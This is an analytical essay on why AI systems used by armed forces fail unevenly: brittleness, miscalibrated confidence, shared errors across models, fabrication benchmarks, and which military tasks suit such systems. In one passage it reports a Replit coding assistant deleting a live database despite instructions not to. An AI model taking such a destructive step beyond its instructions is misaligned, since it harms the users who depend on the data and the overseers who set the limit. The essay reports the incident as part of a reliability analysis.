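# Unevenly reliable AI in military use: how it fails, how it is assured, and when to field it

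## What uneven reliability means and why armed forces care

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems match or beat skilled people at a task on average but sometimes make severe errors that no skilled person would make, in conditions that look no harder than the rest. This uneven reliability makes it hard for armed forces to decide which systems to use and where. Arati Prabhakar, then director of the US defence research agency DARPA, gave an early public warning about it in May 2016 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She said that the best face-recognition systems already outscored most people at identifying images, but that when they are wrong, "they are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong" (FedScoop, *DARPA director cautions on AI's limitations*).

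Her example was a photograph of a baby holding a toothbrush, which a machine had described as a baby with a baseball bat. *Powerful But Limited*, Prabhakar's slides on the same theme, put the bat caption next to a sensible one about a construction worker in an orange vest. A reader can't tell from the wording which caption to doubt.

How much error a user can accept depends partly on what happens without the machine. Prabhakar still saw military uses for AI despite its flaws. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA director clear-eyed and cautious on AI*, she thought AI useful if it could give a pilot an immediate jamming profile for an unfamiliar radar signal, while a self-driving car might be "imperfect in some dangerous ways". The alternative to the jamming system was poor because US aircraft carried a library of jamming profiles but regularly met signals outside it, and building a new countermeasure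 could take years, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from the same speech.

In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, placed the same failure in a short history of AI, which he divided into three waves. In the first, experts write rules and the computer works out their consequences, as tax software does. These programs reason well within their rules but cope badly with the real world. No vehicle got further than eight miles in DARPA's 2004 desert race for self-driving cars, and Launchbury blamed vision systems that could not tell a shadow from a rock. Five cars finished the next year, after teams had turned to machine learning and probabilistic methods. Those methods belong to the second wave, statistical learning, in which engineers run examples through a model and adjust its internal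 numbers, perhaps 100,000 times, until it separates one kind of thing from another.

Launchbury called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". They perform well on average over many cases but can't be relied on in any single case, such as the one a soldier faces. His third wave, contextual adaptation, was mostly a research goal. Its systems would build explanatory models of what they perceive and give reasons for their answers. The scheme is a simplification, and Launchbury later said in Galois' *John Launchbury* (2023) that he devised it partly to put his office's research portfolio into context.

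### Narrow AI, brittleness and two kinds of error

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one bounded task. The running example is a missile-launcher detector, a program that searches aerial images, marks each object it classifies as a launcher, and gives each mark a confidence score.

Narrow systems tend to be brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply in conditions that their training did not cover. CNA, a US defence research organisation, noted in 2020 that superhuman Go programs play badly if someone adds a single row or column to the board. Missy Cummings, a former naval aviator who studies automation, gave another example in her essay for *Policy Roundtable*, a 2020 collection by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues. Image-recognition software identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in their normal poses. In unusual poses it labelled them, variously, as a punching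 bag, a parachute and a bobsled, whereas a person can easily recognise a bus lying on its side.

The launcher detector has a real counterpart. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a case that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program first worked on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program's accuracy in the second setting was "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence was 90%. Because the sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, the test does not show which change caused the poor performance, and Simpson's figures are approximate. The case still illustrates both brittleness and poor calibration (a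 mismatch between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right). An operator who saw the 90% score would have had no cue to check the result.

A launcher detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm where there is no launcher, for instance on a fuel truck, and it can lead to a strike on the wrong people. A false negative is a missed launcher, which leaves a weapon free to fire. A single accuracy figure that counts both errors alike can badly mislead. Suppose the detector searches 10,000 image tiles, ten of which contain a launcher. It finds nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on one in a hundred of the empty tiles. Its accuracy is 99%, yet it has raised about 100 false alarms for nine true ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss every launcher and still be 99.9% accurate.

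### Reliability and average accuracy

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, with clear evidence. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a boundary within which the claim holds, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. A benchmark average alone provides none of these.

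Someone has to decide whether the launcher detector has failed when it marks an inflatable decoy. They also have to write down its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, sensors, targets and enemy behaviour for which the military may use it. Suppose a trial contains 900 images of clear desert, on which the detector is right 97% of the time, and 100 images of snow, on which it is right 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is just above 90%, but the relevant figure for a winter campaign is 30%.

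Data on Maven, the US military's targeting software, show a similar spread. Military Times, citing Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. So the machine does not always outperform people, even on average. A fair human baseline is the measured performance of trained people on the same task in the same conditions, so it would also need the analysts' score in that bad weather, because cloud hampers people too.

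Researchers have begun to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields:

- consistency, or the same behaviour when the same task recurs;
- robustness, or stable performance when inputs or surroundings vary;
- predictability, or confidence scores that track success;
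- safety, by which they mean a limit on how severe a failure can be.

Their measure of outcome consistency can differ between systems with the same average success rate. They run each task several times, take the success rate p for that task, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two systems both succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, so every p is 1 or 0 and its score is 1. The second succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and its score is 0.36. A commander can avoid using the first system for the two tasks it cannot do, but can't avoid the second system's failures this way because it may fail on any task.

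A fixed image detector may give the same answer every time it processes the same image, and so score perfectly on this measure, but still fail on a slightly different image that a person would call identical. Robustness and predictability matter more for such a detector. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their combined reliability score, arguing that averaging would hide rare catastrophes. For comparison, they cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

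Armed forces use two checks, verification and validation, to apply these ideas to a decision. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirement, such as finding 95% of launchers in images from the named sensor at the named angles. Validation checks whether a system that meets the requirement does the job its users need. A detector that passes verification may still fail validation if the real enemy parks launchers under trees and the requirement didn't mention trees. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the system will behave as required in the stated conditions. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold once someone changes the model, its data or its tools.

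### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. There is only weak evidence that this breadth cures brittleness, even though a model trained on much of the internet should meet fewer conditions that its training didn't cover. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that accuracy rose while overall reliability improved little. The leading developers' models scored similarly, and consistency and predictability needed the most work. The tests didn't include deliberate attacks, so they make any system meant for war look more reliable than it would be.

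Some failures are obvious. Rabanser and colleagues describe a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Other errors are harder to notice. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an Air Force trial in which AI planning aids produced more courses of action, faster, but some were unworkable for subtle reasons, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A plan that sends tanks on an air mission is easy to reject, but spotting a mismatched sensor takes an expert with time to read the plan, and the tool's speed tends to leave less time for that.

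In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of the models that his company, Anthropic, sells, but he called frontier systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He offered no measurements, and he was writing during a contract dispute over that use. Still, he was at least not overselling his product when he called it unfit for a customer's purpose.

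### How military needs differ

Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that Launchbury once ran, contrasted defence with industry in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). Companies look for a business case and a broad customer base, and want both quickly. An adversary may force a defence ministry to use AI for decisions on which lives depend. Turek said summarising paperwork is "a far cry from making a life or death decision", or even from recommending one to a person. His office wanted "AI that we can bet our lives on" without being foolish to do so.

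DARPA is an independent research and development agency within the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025. It funds early research to establish whether a new technology can work. Its programmes address uneven reliability through mathematical proof, limits on what a system can do in operation, adversarial testing, and better human judgement about when to rely on a machine.

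The most serious problem for armed forces is that errors kill people and cannot be reversed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. AI's role is less clear in a more recent case. On 28 February 2026 a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible, and critics of the wider campaign blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points instead to an ageing target database, and reports that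 some targeting specialists want more AI, to cross-check targets against public maps. On this evidence, a targeting process that included AI failed, but no one has demonstrated that a detector made the error.

Training data is also scarce. Launchbury estimated that training a system to read handwriting takes 50,000 to 100,000 examples. Developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every side in any weather, but few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* adds that military archives may hold many overhead images but very few from other angles, because nobody needed them at the time. Developers fill the gap with artificial images, which may not match real ones closely. Turek observed that even the government's large stores of satellite images are small compared with the internet-scale data used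 to train the leading commercial models.

An opponent can also change the conditions on purpose. Turek described stickers that attackers design to make a recognition program miss an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. Cruder methods such as nets, decoys and new paint can also make a target look different from those in the training images. An average error rate from testing holds in war only if difficult cases turn up as often as they did in the test. If the launcher detector fails on one image in a hundred because of a particular netting pattern, an enemy who discovers this will use that netting, and the failure will become common.

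Armed forces also cannot choose freely when and where to fight. A robotaxi company can start in a sunny city and suspend service when it snows. A brigade that bought its detector for the desert may find itself in a northern forest in January, with a small onboard computer and no link to a data centre. Cummings argued in 2020 that new situations are the very nature of warfare, and that any AI that has to reason about them would probably be extremely unreliable. She also noted that very few fielded military systems relied on AI at the time.

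That is no longer so, because a force that goes without AI is now at a disadvantage. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had occupied 2,000 in 2003. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. These figures measure manpower and pace, not how many of the targets were correct. But a force that needs a hundred times the staff for the same work is slower and exposes more people to danger, and its enemy may be willing to use imperfect software.

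The Department of War (2026) made this argument official policy in its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a model does and what its users intend. He did not estimate either risk. Which risk is greater could well differ between a program that drafts supply schedules and one that picks out launchers to bomb.

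## Why a system that scores well still fails without warning

A force can work around a weakness it knows about, but the weaknesses of machine-learning systems are hard to know in advance because of how engineers build and test these systems. Training adjusts a model until it does well on a collection of examples, and the usual test draws more examples from the same collection. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on any other kind of material.

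### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. In its simplest form, only the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the launcher detector is right 98% of the time in clear air and 30% of the time in fog. On a test set with 5% foggy images, it scores 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 30 = 94.6%. If a unit then uses it on a coast where 60% of the images are foggy, its accuracy falls to 0.40 × 98 + 0.60 × 30 = 57.2%. The model and its accuracy in each condition are unchanged, but every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of foggy images lowers overall accuracy by 6.8 points.

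Anyone with both figures and a weather forecast could have predicted that drop. A drop is much harder to predict when nobody has collected images of the new condition, because then there is no figure for it.

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force target-recognition program that was right only about 25% of the time after the sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* calls the change "a subtle tweak". It is subtle to a person who knows the missile, but large in the pixels, because the missile's side profile disappears and several objects appear where the earlier data had one. Yet the program assigned 90% confidence to its answers. If the 25% applied to individual detections, an analyst who received 100 of them would have expected about ten to be wrong, when about 75 were.

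Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data, not the algorithm. He did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing automatic target recognition. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former naval aviator, similarly said that systems become brittle when their training data contain too many images of one kind, or from one vantage point, and too few of others.

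In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) doubted that the obvious remedy, collecting the missing data, would go far enough, because every new sensor and every new condition it meets requires a large new set of training data. In her driving examples, snow on part of a lane marking or a branch across part of a traffic sign could defeat the software. A driver fills in the hidden part from experience, which Cummings called top-down reasoning, but she argued that the software only works upwards from the sensor data. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers, so data and engineering have probably filled more of these gaps than she expected. An air force, however, has few chances to photograph enemy missiles, so it is less able to collect the data it lacks.

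### Shortcuts, and models that only look alike

A model may also learn from good images to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the target, which is called shortcut learning. Suppose 95% of the launchers in a satellite image archive stand on concrete pads, because satellites photographed most of them at their home bases, while only 2% of the empty image tiles show a pad. The rule "mark every pad" then finds 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 2% of the empty tiles. Training favours any rule that separates tiles with launchers from empty ones, and a pale square of concrete is easier to pick out than the outline of a truck. The rule also scores well on test images from the same archive. If the crews drive their launchers into the woods when war comes, the detector misses nearly all of them and marks helicopter pads instead.

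Cummings' account of image recognition helps explain why training doesn't correct this. She describes software that breaks a picture into edges, where dark meets light, and learns which clusters of edges go with which label. This is a simplification, since later stages of a modern network combine edges into much richer patterns. But unless someone has outlined the launcher, the labels in the training data record only that it is present, not which part of the picture is launcher and which is ground. Even with an outline, the network can still learn a shortcut, such as a paint scheme that only one regiment uses.

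A related problem is underspecification, in which several rules fit the training and test data equally well, and a model could learn any of them. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce two detectors that both score 95%, one relying mostly on the vehicle's outline and the other mostly on the pad. In a forest the first might still find 85% of launchers and the second 10%. These numbers are invented, but any test can only distinguish models that behave differently on it. A buyer therefore cannot tell from equal scores which of two bids will hold up in the field.

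There is also no established theory of how deep-learning models generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned to new cases, according to a 2024 review by Grote, Genin and Sullivan cited in Carchidi's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026). An engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge of a new design will fail, but nobody can yet predict whether a large image network will fail on a new kind of terrain without trying it there.

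### Rare cases and misplaced confidence

Some conditions are so rare that neither the training data nor the test contains them. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows an odd arrangement, such as a launcher half hidden under a fallen bridge. A test of 1,000 images then has roughly a 90% chance of containing no such case, but a force that scans 10,000 images a day will encounter an average of one a day.

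A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 created a rare situation on a large scale when it knocked out traffic signals. A number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended its service for the day. According to Carchidi, the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck seem to have been unable to handle so many sudden failures at once. The failures could have been worse if the cars had not stopped. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) are harmless, while a few are catastrophic. A trial that produced twenty harmless failures therefore gives little idea of how bad the worst failure could be.

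A classifier often remains confident when its input is unfamiliar because of how it calculates confidence. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels, "launcher" and "background", the confidence in "launcher" is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the raw score for "launcher" minus the raw score for "background". A difference of 2.2 gives 90% confidence, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99%.

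This formula only compares the labels with each other. It does not measure how much the image differs from the training data, and there is no label for "unlike anything in training". An overhead view of a fuel depot may contain strong versions of a few features that appeared with launchers in training, which gives "launcher" a large lead and a confidence of 99%. Ordinary training does not produce a check for unfamiliar input, but engineers can add one.

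### Errors that every copy shares

If one copy of a detector misses a launcher in an image, every other copy that processes the image will miss it too, whereas ten analysts who each miss a launcher will probably not all miss the same one. A force that replaces analysts with copies of a program therefore loses the chance for one analyst to catch what another missed, and it may never have noticed that it had this protection.

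We can calculate the size of that protection. Suppose n people or models each estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging their estimates multiplies the typical error by √[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n]. For three estimators with independent errors (r = 0), the average has 58% of the typical error of a single estimate. At r = 0.2 the figure is 68%, and at r = 1, which describes identical copies, it stays at 100% however many copies are added.

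Buying models from different companies may reduce errors only slightly, because the models tend to make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging all three forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8%. By comparison, Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

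The contrast is probably overstated. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, scored 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any particular misconception. The models also date from around 2024.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company, or with the same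 underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. People would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the study had no human group on the leaderboard questions to show by how much.

Shared errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models would lower the vote's score even if errors were not shared. Still, agreement among a dozen models gives a commander less reason for confidence than agreement among a dozen independent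 sources would.

The same caution applies to a tool that produces many options. In the Air Force's DASH-2 exercise, human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for a strike, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. If a tool has an incorrect model of how a sensor behaves in rain, all ten plans can contain the same error, and choosing among them won't remove it.

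Human errors only partly cancel out. Analysts who took the same course and read the same briefing may also share a blind spot. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT appeared, the pattern of human forecasting errors across five subject areas already resembled that of the models. Five areas are too few to be conclusive, but models could plausibly learn common mistakes from text that people wrote. Human reviewers would then be least likely to catch those mistakes.

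### Rewording and fabricated answers

Language models have all of these problems, plus two that image detectors don't. One is sensitivity to wording. A model converts the exact text of a request into numbers and computes likely next words from them, so two requests that mean the same thing to a person are different inputs to the model.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect by rewriting each task five ways without changing its meaning. They divided a model's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals, so a model that dropped from 80% to 68% would score 0.85. Models differed widely on this measure, and the newest ones were only modestly better. The same models performed well when the researchers made the models' software tools fail at random. This is backwards by human standards, since a clerk who can work around a crashed database does not get confused when a customer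 says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The measure may understate the problem because it compares averages. If rewording made a model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the model would still get a perfect score.

Even identical wording can produce different results. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the setting that adds randomness to its choice of words, but the outcomes still varied. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may do the steps in a different order from an idle one, which can slightly change the rounding. That small difference can change one word, and everything after it may then differ.

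The other problem is fabrication, which researchers usually call hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with material the user supplied, and distinguishes it from factual error. If a model whose training ended in 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not fabricated.

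Researchers from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published the benchmark in April 2025. They tested 13 models, ten with openly available weights and three commercial. For the main test, they took 5,000 Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over ten levels of obscurity, and had a language model write a short factual question from each. Writing new questions for each evaluation makes it hard for developers to train on the answers. A second test asked about things that do not exist, such as a species whose name the researchers had assembled from parts of real names, or a bookshop that another model had invented. The correct response was to say that the model had no information. Another language model marked the answers, and its judgments of correctness on the factual questions were about 96% accurate.

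The table shows four of the 13 models. The first three columns, calculated from the published rates, give each model's results per 100 factual questions, and the last shows how often the model accepted an invented thing as real.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Accepted an invented thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 43 | 4 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32 | 12 | 57 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18 | 19 | 64 | 40% |
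| Mistral 7B | 17 | 75 | 8 | 86% |

Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B gave almost the same number of right answers, but Mistral gave four times as many wrong ones. A test that counted only right answers would rank them about equal. Llama 3.1 405B was the most careful of the 13 models, getting 27% of its attempted answers wrong, but it did so by declining more than half of the questions, even though every question had an answer. GPT-4o answered nearly everything and was wrong 45% of the time.

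These numbers have since been cited misleadingly in the military debate. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries and invent answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time. The 85% and 94% figures come from small models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which were not at the frontier even then. None of the 13 models was newer than 2024, so the results can't show how often the models that the Pentagon uses in 2026 make things up. They do show that a model's tendency to decline to answer matters as much as its knowledge.

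How often a model fabricates also depends heavily on the task. When GPT-4o summarised a news article it was given, only 1.5% of its summaries contradicted or went beyond the source, according to a December 2024 leaderboard that Bang and colleagues cite. They also review a test in which models had to answer from supplied documents that did not contain the answer. The models often answered anyway, with undue confidence. An intelligence officer might ask for a summary of a captured report and then ask which unit wrote it. If the report doesn't name the unit, the second request is far riskier, though it may well look easier to the officer.

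### Whether the gaps are shrinking

Models have improved a lot since 2024, so some of these failures may be disappearing. One way to check is to compare what a model can do half the time with what it can do most of the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, does this with task horizons. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts those success rates.

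METR estimated in May 2026 that the length of task Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could complete was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports METR's 80% figure as three hours and six minutes. A user who wants the model to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, must pick tasks no more than about a fifth as long.

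An 80% success rate is still too low for much military work. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending a curve of METR's type through the two published points gives a 99% horizon of around four minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it roughly shows how fast the usable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

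METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several warnings about its figures. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are eight hours or longer. Nearly all of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than experienced insiders. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

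The same page reports a direct measurement of uneven reliability. METR ran an agent based on GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, several times on each of a set of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because the tasks take people a broadly similar time, a supervisor could not have used that time to predict which ones the agent would fail.

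Two research groups have measured consistency separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Whether a model succeeded on one run remained a poor guide to whether it would succeed on the next, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service but hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

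Their results on confidence are more mixed than the gain in calibration suggests. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how well confidence separates successes from failures. This separation generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where it got worse in some of the most recent models. The customer-service set had only 26 usable tasks, and the researchers ran each benchmark with a single software setup, so small differences between models mean little.

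Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the standard formula error = bias² + variance to separate errors that repeat on every attempt (bias) from errors that change between attempts (variance). They put each question to a model at least 30 times and measured variance's share of the total error. In every frontier model they tested, that share rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was about the same.

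Size had a less uniform effect. In one family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. A model can improve even as variance, the inconsistent part of its error, becomes a larger share of the total. If total error halves from 40 to 20 while the share of variance doubles from a quarter to a half, the inconsistent part stays at 10 and the whole improvement comes from the repeatable part. But repeatable errors are the ones that a tester can find and write into the operating conditions. Running the model several times and combining the answers does reduce inconsistent errors.

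The argument that scale is closing the gaps is strongest for a task that stays the same. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of task that a model completes at those success rates. If both keep growing at the same rate, a task that models now complete half the time will be completed 80% of the time once the horizons have grown about fivefold, and later nearly every time. Larger models in the same family also tended to fabricate less in the HalluLens tests. On this view, a staff that wants to use a model to format supply requests only has to wait for the models to improve.

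The opposing argument is that people rarely keep giving a better model the same work. As the horizons lengthen, they give it longer tasks, where success is again far from certain. The two horizons grow at about the same rate, so the ratio between them stays about the same, and the range of tasks that a model can do sometimes but not dependably shifts towards longer tasks without narrowing. Kim and colleagues also found that as models become more accurate, their remaining errors overlap more, which makes a second model less useful as a check.

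For a military buyer, the second case seems stronger at present, because the pressure to assign more ambitious work is high and run-to-run consistency has barely improved. The first case may well be right for a bounded task that nobody expands. Neither case transfers easily to the launcher detector, because all these measurements come from language models, which have far more training data.

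## Choosing tasks that suit an unevenly reliable system

An armed force can make good use of an unevenly reliable system if it picks work where errors do little harm or a check catches them in time. The choice should start from a military problem, not the technology. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* illustrates this with a car factory that can produce ten engines and 100 wheels a month. Tripling the output of wheels still gives ten cars, because engines are the bottleneck. Similarly, software that makes fighters deadlier in the air may change little if enemy missiles are destroying their runways.

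Where AI could relieve a real bottleneck, five questions help to decide whether a system suits the task:

1. How bad is the worst error? The worst plausible outcome matters more here than the usual one.
2. Can anyone undo it? A depot can take back a wrong delivery, but nobody can take back a missile.
3. Can someone check the output for less than it cost to produce? A finished sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve.
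4. How bounded are the conditions? A task is bounded if its designers can list, more or less completely, the situations that can arise in it.
5. How well do people do the task now? They may do it badly, slowly or not at all.

Harm comes first because a high success rate can't make up for a bad enough failure.

### What a rare severe error costs

Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time, makes minor errors 0.9% of the time and makes severe errors 0.1% of the time. A minor error does 1 unit of harm and a severe one does 10,000. The machine's average harm per decision is 0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000, or about 10. A person doing the same work is right only about 95% of the time but makes a severe error in only one decision in a million, so the person's average harm is 0.05 × 1 + 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.06. The machine does about 170 times as much harm as the person, even though it makes a fifth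 as many errors.

If a check catches 99% of the machine's severe errors, the machine's expected cost falls to 0.009 + 0.1, or about 0.11. That is still nearly twice the person's expected cost, and the check would have to catch about 99.5% of severe errors to make the two equal. These figures leave out wages, delay and the price of the check, any of which could change the decision.

The result also depends on how bad the worst error is. If a severe error did 10 units of harm instead of 10,000, the machine's expected harm would be 0.019 and the person's 0.05, so the machine would be the better choice without any check. Their expected harm is equal when a severe error does about 41 times as much harm as a minor one.

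Almost all of the expected harm from the machine comes from its severe errors, which occur at a rate of 0.1%. A trial of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none. The 99% figure for the check is also hard to measure, because it has to describe severe errors specifically. A second language model is a doubtful checker because it may make the same errors as the first.

### Four military uses

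The table applies the questions to four uses. A maintenance forecast is a prediction, usually from sensor readings, of when a part will fail.

| | Document summaries | Maintenance forecasts | Software repair | Target identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error | A commander acts on an invented or missing fact | A part fails in flight | A patch breaks a vital function | A strike kills the wrong people |
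| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until someone acts on it | A needless repair, yes; a crash, no | Usually, by restoring the old version | No |
| Is there a cheap check? | For invented facts, but not for omissions | For alarms, but not for missed faults | For crashes, less so for side effects | Rarely |
| How bounded are the conditions? | Loosely, since documents vary | Fairly well, for a familiar fleet | Fairly well, since the code is available | Poorly, since the enemy changes them |
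| How well do people do now? | Well, if they have time to read | Fixed schedules replace some sound parts | Well, but experts are scarce | Imperfectly |

When a summary quotes its source beside each claim, a reader can confirm in seconds that the claim is in the source. But to find out what the summary omitted, the reader has to read the whole document, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Summaries therefore suit an officer deciding which reports to read in full much better than one who must carry out a long order, where one missing exception could be disastrous.

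The danger of a wrong maintenance forecast depends on how the squadron uses it. If the software predicts that a pump is about to fail, a mechanic can open the panel and look, but a pump it passes as sound prompts no such check. A squadron that uses forecasts to add inspections to its existing schedule keeps the protection it already had, and false alarms only create extra work. If it uses them to skip inspections, it relies on the software to miss nothing.

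Target identification also divides into a safer task and a more dangerous one. Maxar, a satellite company, estimates that a human analyst would need 85 years to identify every object in one day of its imagery. According to CSIS, the company's software picks out images with recent changes so that analysts can look at those first. A false alarm wastes a little of an analyst's time. If the software misses an image, the result is often no worse than before, because nobody would have had time to look at it. The result is worse if an analyst would otherwise have checked that image on a hunch.

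Using the same detector to choose what to strike is much harder to justify, because errors are lethal and confirming a target may require another sensor or a separate source. Conditions also vary by theatre. The Maven targeting programme employed about 400 people to label images, mostly of deserts and the vehicles common there. CSIS warns that matching its performance elsewhere would take more work, even with the same models and sensors. Human analysts have also outscored Maven, which weakens the case for handing over this decision on the grounds that people do it poorly.

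### A fallible generator with a dependable checker

Software repairs are unusually easy to check because a computer can run the program and test the result. Engineers can therefore pair a generator that is often wrong with a checker that is rarely wrong, and discard whatever fails the check. DARPA tried this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Competing teams built systems that found and repaired security flaws in open-source software (whose code anyone may read and reuse) without human help. Before the results were in, Matt Turek of DARPA speculated in his CSIS interview that strong entries might combine language models with older, rule-based tools. Code is made of symbols with exact meanings, so these tools can analyze it precisely.

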